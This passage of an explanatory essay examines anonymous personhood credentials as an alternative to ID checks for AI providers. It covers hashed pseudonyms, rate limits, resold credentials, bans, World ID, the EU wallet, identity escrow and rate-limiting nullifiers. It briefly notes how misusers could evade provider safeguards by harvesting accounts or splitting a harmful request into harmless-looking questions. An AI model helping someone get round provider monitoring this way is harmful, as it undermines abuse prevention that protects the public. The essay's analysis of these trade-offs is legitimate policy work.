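*H* is a function that is easy to calculate and practically impossible to reverse. The proof also covers this calculation, so Marta can't invent a value for *n*. If she tries to open a second account, the same inputs give the same *n*, and Anthropic can refuse the account. At OpenAI the second input is different, so she has a different pseudonym there. The two companies can't tell from the pseudonyms that they have the same customer, even if the issuer helps them.

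A harvester who needs 334 accounts would need 334 people's credentials, as under OpenAI's limit of one verification per person, but the provider would hold no passports. The provider could also give each person free credit only once. It could relax the limit for freelancers with several clients by adding a number to the calculation. If Anthropic accepts *H*(*s*, "Anthropic", *i*) for *i* = 1, 2 and 3, everyone can have three accounts that Anthropic cannot link to one another.

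The same trick can limit requests. Let *i* run from 1 to 1,000 and include the date:

*H*(*s*, "Anthropic", date, *i*)

Each request carries a new value and a proof that *i* is in the permitted range. On the 1,001st request of the day, Marta has to reuse a value, which Anthropic will notice. Cryptographers have worked on such schemes since at least 2004, the date of a paper on "K-times anonymous authentication" cited in *STAR* (2026), a proposal for anonymous rate limits. *STAR* also cites a 2025 draft of an internet standard.

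For an AI provider, this second version may hide too much. Anthropic could count requests but not tell which came from the same person, so someone could split an attack into twelve harmless-looking questions, as a transfer station's customer can. A stable pseudonym for each service lets the provider follow an account over time without knowing its owner's name.

Marta is also less anonymous than the mathematics alone would make her. Anthropic sees her network address and anything personal she types, as well as her card details if she pays by card. Adler and colleagues warn that the credential does not prevent these other ways of tracking people. To get the credential's full benefit, a provider would have to accept anonymous payments, which have their own fraud problems.

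### Sold and duplicate credentials

The mathematics behind a proof-of-uniqueness credential cannot stop its holder from selling it. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on the cost of Sybil attacks, notes that the guarantees of such systems hold only to the extent that people cannot resell or share their credentials. Idena was a network that verified people by having them all solve tests at the same time. By May 2022, 23 parties controlled at least about 40% of its accounts, many by paying participants for their keys, according to Porcelli's *Clear Human Web* (2026). Criminals also buy identity documents and face images directly from willing people in Latin America and Eastern Europe, according to TechRadar's *Like selling your virtual soul*.

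Adler and colleagues would make credentials expire or ask holders to prove regularly that they are still the original owner. They also expect people to want more money for their only credential than for one they could easily replace. This seems right for someone who uses Claude every day, but a person who has never heard of Claude gives up little by selling one. A seller can also keep the credential, use it to open an account and sell only the account.

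Some cryptographers have proposed making it risky to sell a token. In one design that Porcelli describes, a seller who helps a buyer use the token risks letting the buyer steal the secret behind it. This would deter people whose secret also protects other things they value, but honest people who fall for a scam could also lose more.

Duplicate credentials are a different problem, because a person can hold them legitimately. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single government or company can cut a person off from the internet. Each issuer gives a person one credential, so a provider that trusts three issuers may give one person three accounts. The harvester then needs only 112 cooperative people for 334 accounts. Issuers that rely on the same ID card could check privately whether someone has already used it to get a credential, and a provider could favour issuers whose members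 don't overlap, such as two states that each enrol only their own residents.

IPTF, a privacy group within the Ethereum blockchain project, cites a proposal by Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin that *N* identities should cost about *N*² times as much as one. If one identity costs $10, three would cost $90, which someone with a real need could afford, and 334 would cost about $1.1 million. This works against one person collecting identities, but a recruiter who hires 334 strangers with one identity each would pay only $3,340 for the identities.

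An issuer that cheats is an even greater danger. If it signs credentials for people who don't exist, no provider that trusts it can limit how many accounts one person opens. A government that wanted to help its own AI companies could do this at almost no cost. A provider would have to stop accepting that issuer's credentials, which would also shut out all the honest people who had enrolled there.

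### Lost credentials and banned users

A user who loses the phone holding her credential needs a new one. If the issuer kept no link between her and her old key, it can't tell which key to cancel. If it gives her a new credential anyway, anybody can get a second one by claiming to have lost the first. Keeping the link avoids this problem, but the issuer then holds more personal data. Adler and colleagues suggest backup codes or short expiry dates, so that a person without a backup waits, say, a month for the next round of issuance. That wait is tolerable for a chat account but much less so for a company's live service.

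Recovery can also undo a ban. Suppose Anthropic bans Marta and stores her pseudonym on a blocklist. If she returns with the same credential, she produces the same pseudonym *n*, and Anthropic turns her away without knowing her name. But if she gets a replacement credential with a new secret, her pseudonym changes and the ban no longer works. To keep the ban in force, the issuer would have to derive the secret from something permanent or pass on the cancelled pseudonyms.

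An effective ban also benefits other customers. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites work by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick on pseudonyms that are easy to replace. When anyone can return under a new name, a community has to distrust all newcomers, which is wasteful. Friedman and Resnick propose a free pseudonym that its owner can't replace. An AI provider that knew banned users could not return might give new customers higher limits on their first day.

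An irreplaceable pseudonym would also make mistakes much more serious. At present, a customer whom a classifier wrongly flags can often open another account, even if the rules forbid it. With a pseudonym that can't be replaced, one wrong decision could exclude that customer from the service for life, so bans would need expiry dates and an appeal that a human reads.

### World ID and the European wallet

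World ID, the best-known system of this kind, uses a device called the Orb to photograph a person's face and irises. The Orb turns the iris images into a code and checks that the person has not enrolled before. It then sends the encrypted images to the person's phone and deletes its own copy, according to World's description in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*. World says it has verified about 18 million people. It also offers weaker checks based on an official ID or a selfie, Biometric Update reports. A provider that wants to confirm that each user is a different person would therefore have to require the Orb.

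The company has tried to deal with both lost and sold credentials. Until April 2026 a World ID was tied to one device, but users now have a recoverable account, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. World can also compare a live selfie with the Orb's picture, which stays on the user's phone. The new version creates a different nullifier for each verification. This protects privacy, but a service that wants to keep out a banned user also needs a value that stays the same across verifications.

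Regulators in several countries have objected to the scans. Kenya's High Court ordered World's companies to delete the biometric data they had collected there, and Hong Kong's privacy commissioner told the project to stop scanning (Torpey, 2026, *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*). The Philippine regulator found that paying people in cryptocurrency had made their consent invalid. An AI provider that offered free credit in return for an iris scan could face the same objection. OpenAI would also have a conflict of interest, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded World.

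The European Union starts from government records instead. By December 2026, every member state must offer its residents a free *digital identity wallet* containing identity data that must be unique within that state. Porcelli shows that the wallet does not yet meet either of the two main requirements for personhood credentials. If the wallet presents the identity data in the ordinary way, two services can recognise the same person. The wallet can instead create a separate pseudonym for each service, but users can delete a pseudonym and get another, so pseudonyms don't enforce one account per person.

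| | The 2024 design | World ID | EU wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit per person | One credential per issuer | One per person at the Orb level | One set of identity data per state, but no limit on pseudonyms |
| Can services link a user? | No | Not through the credential, according to World | Yes, if the wallet shows the identity data plainly |
| Can a service keep out a banned user? | Yes, by storing the pseudonym | Only with a value that stays the same | Not reliably, because users can replace pseudonyms |
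| Who is left out? | Depends on the issuers | People who can't reach an Orb or won't use one | People without an EU identity record or a suitable device |

Porcelli proposes an intermediate step that could work with the first wallets. A single issuer checks the user's wallet and signs a fixed number of tokens without seeing them. The user's browser spends one token at each website visit, and the website learns only that a trusted issuer signed it. Because the website gets no pseudonym, it cannot refuse a particular abuser, and the issuer can't help because it never sees the visits. The token limit also applies to each pseudonym at the issuer, and users can still replace those pseudonyms. Porcelli thinks both problems can be solved once wallets support one fixed pseudonym per person and service.

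OpenAI and Anthropic would have to change their own rules as well, since both refuse digital IDs.

### What a provider loses without a name

If Marta uses Claude to break into a bank, Anthropic can ban her pseudonym but cannot give the police a name from its verification records. By design, the issuer can't identify her from the pseudonym either. Investigators would still have her network address, payment details and prompts. But a careful attacker hides the first two, so if a provider replaced ID checks with personhood credentials, investigators would lose a lead when they had few others.

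Not knowing a user's name matters less if the name would have been false, as a professional criminal's often would be. But having to show a real passport may deter an amateur, and anonymous credentials give up that deterrent to protect everyone else's privacy.

A credential that proves only uniqueness doesn't show the holder's country or profession, so Anthropic could not use it alone to apply its regional restrictions or admit a virologist to its biology programme. Adler and colleagues point out that people could combine it with other credentials. Marta could prove that she lives in Portugal, or that a university employs her, without giving her name. But each extra fact narrows the group she might belong to. Millions of people live in Portugal, but only a handful may be virologists at a high-containment laboratory there. No credential can certify what she intends to do, and a personal one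 doesn't show who owns the company that uses the account.

Providers could sensibly use anonymous credentials for ordinary accounts, where the main worry is one party with thousands of them, and ask for names where they relax their safeguards. They would then hold far fewer copies of passports. A tester who wants help writing exploits has a weaker claim to anonymity than a student who wants help with an essay. This approach doesn't address the lone misuser who gets what they need from an ordinary account. For that case, some people would keep the name but restrict access to it.

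### Identity in escrow

Under *identity escrow*, a third party can reveal the name behind a pseudonym in defined circumstances. Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya described an anonymous credential system with this option in 2001. In a typical version, Marta's phone encrypts her name so that only a trustee can read it, and proves to Anthropic that the encrypted text contains the name on her credential. Anthropic stores the encrypted text. If a court approves, the trustee decrypts that one name.

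A single trustee would be an obvious target for hackers and governments. The system can instead split the decryption key among five trustees so that decryption requires any three of them. If each has a 5% chance of being compromised over ten years and the risks are independent, the chance that at least three are compromised is about 0.12%. But if all five are in one country, its government can compel them all. Placing them in different countries reduces this risk but slows legitimate investigations.

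Escrow can also miss the people it is meant to identify. In 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls while two agencies held the pieces of each key for the police. A year later the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption while defeating the escrow. People who wanted to evade the police could have done so, while the government kept everyone else's keys. Escrow for AI accounts would have a similar weakness, since a criminal using a hired credential would have someone else's name held in escrow.

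Another approach needs no trustee, because a user who breaks a limit exposes their own secret. In a *rate-limiting nullifier*, each request reveals one point on a straight line, *y* = *s* + *ax*, where *s* is the user's secret, *x* depends on the text of the request and *a* changes with every time slot. A single request doesn't reveal the secret, because many lines pass through one point, but two requests in the same slot reveal the whole line. For example, if the points are (2, 13) and (5, 22), the slope is 3 and the secret is 13 − 3 × 2 = 7. Real systems do the same calculation with much larger numbers.

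This punishes someone who exceeds a quota, such as a harvester with too few credentials. It could also punish Marta if a bug made her program send two different requests in one slot. It would never expose a lone misuser who asks twenty dangerous questions within the limit. Only a trustee could expose that person, and someone would have to decide which questions justify it. Once a trustee can unlock names, a government that first allowed it for bomb-making could later allow it for leaks to journalists.
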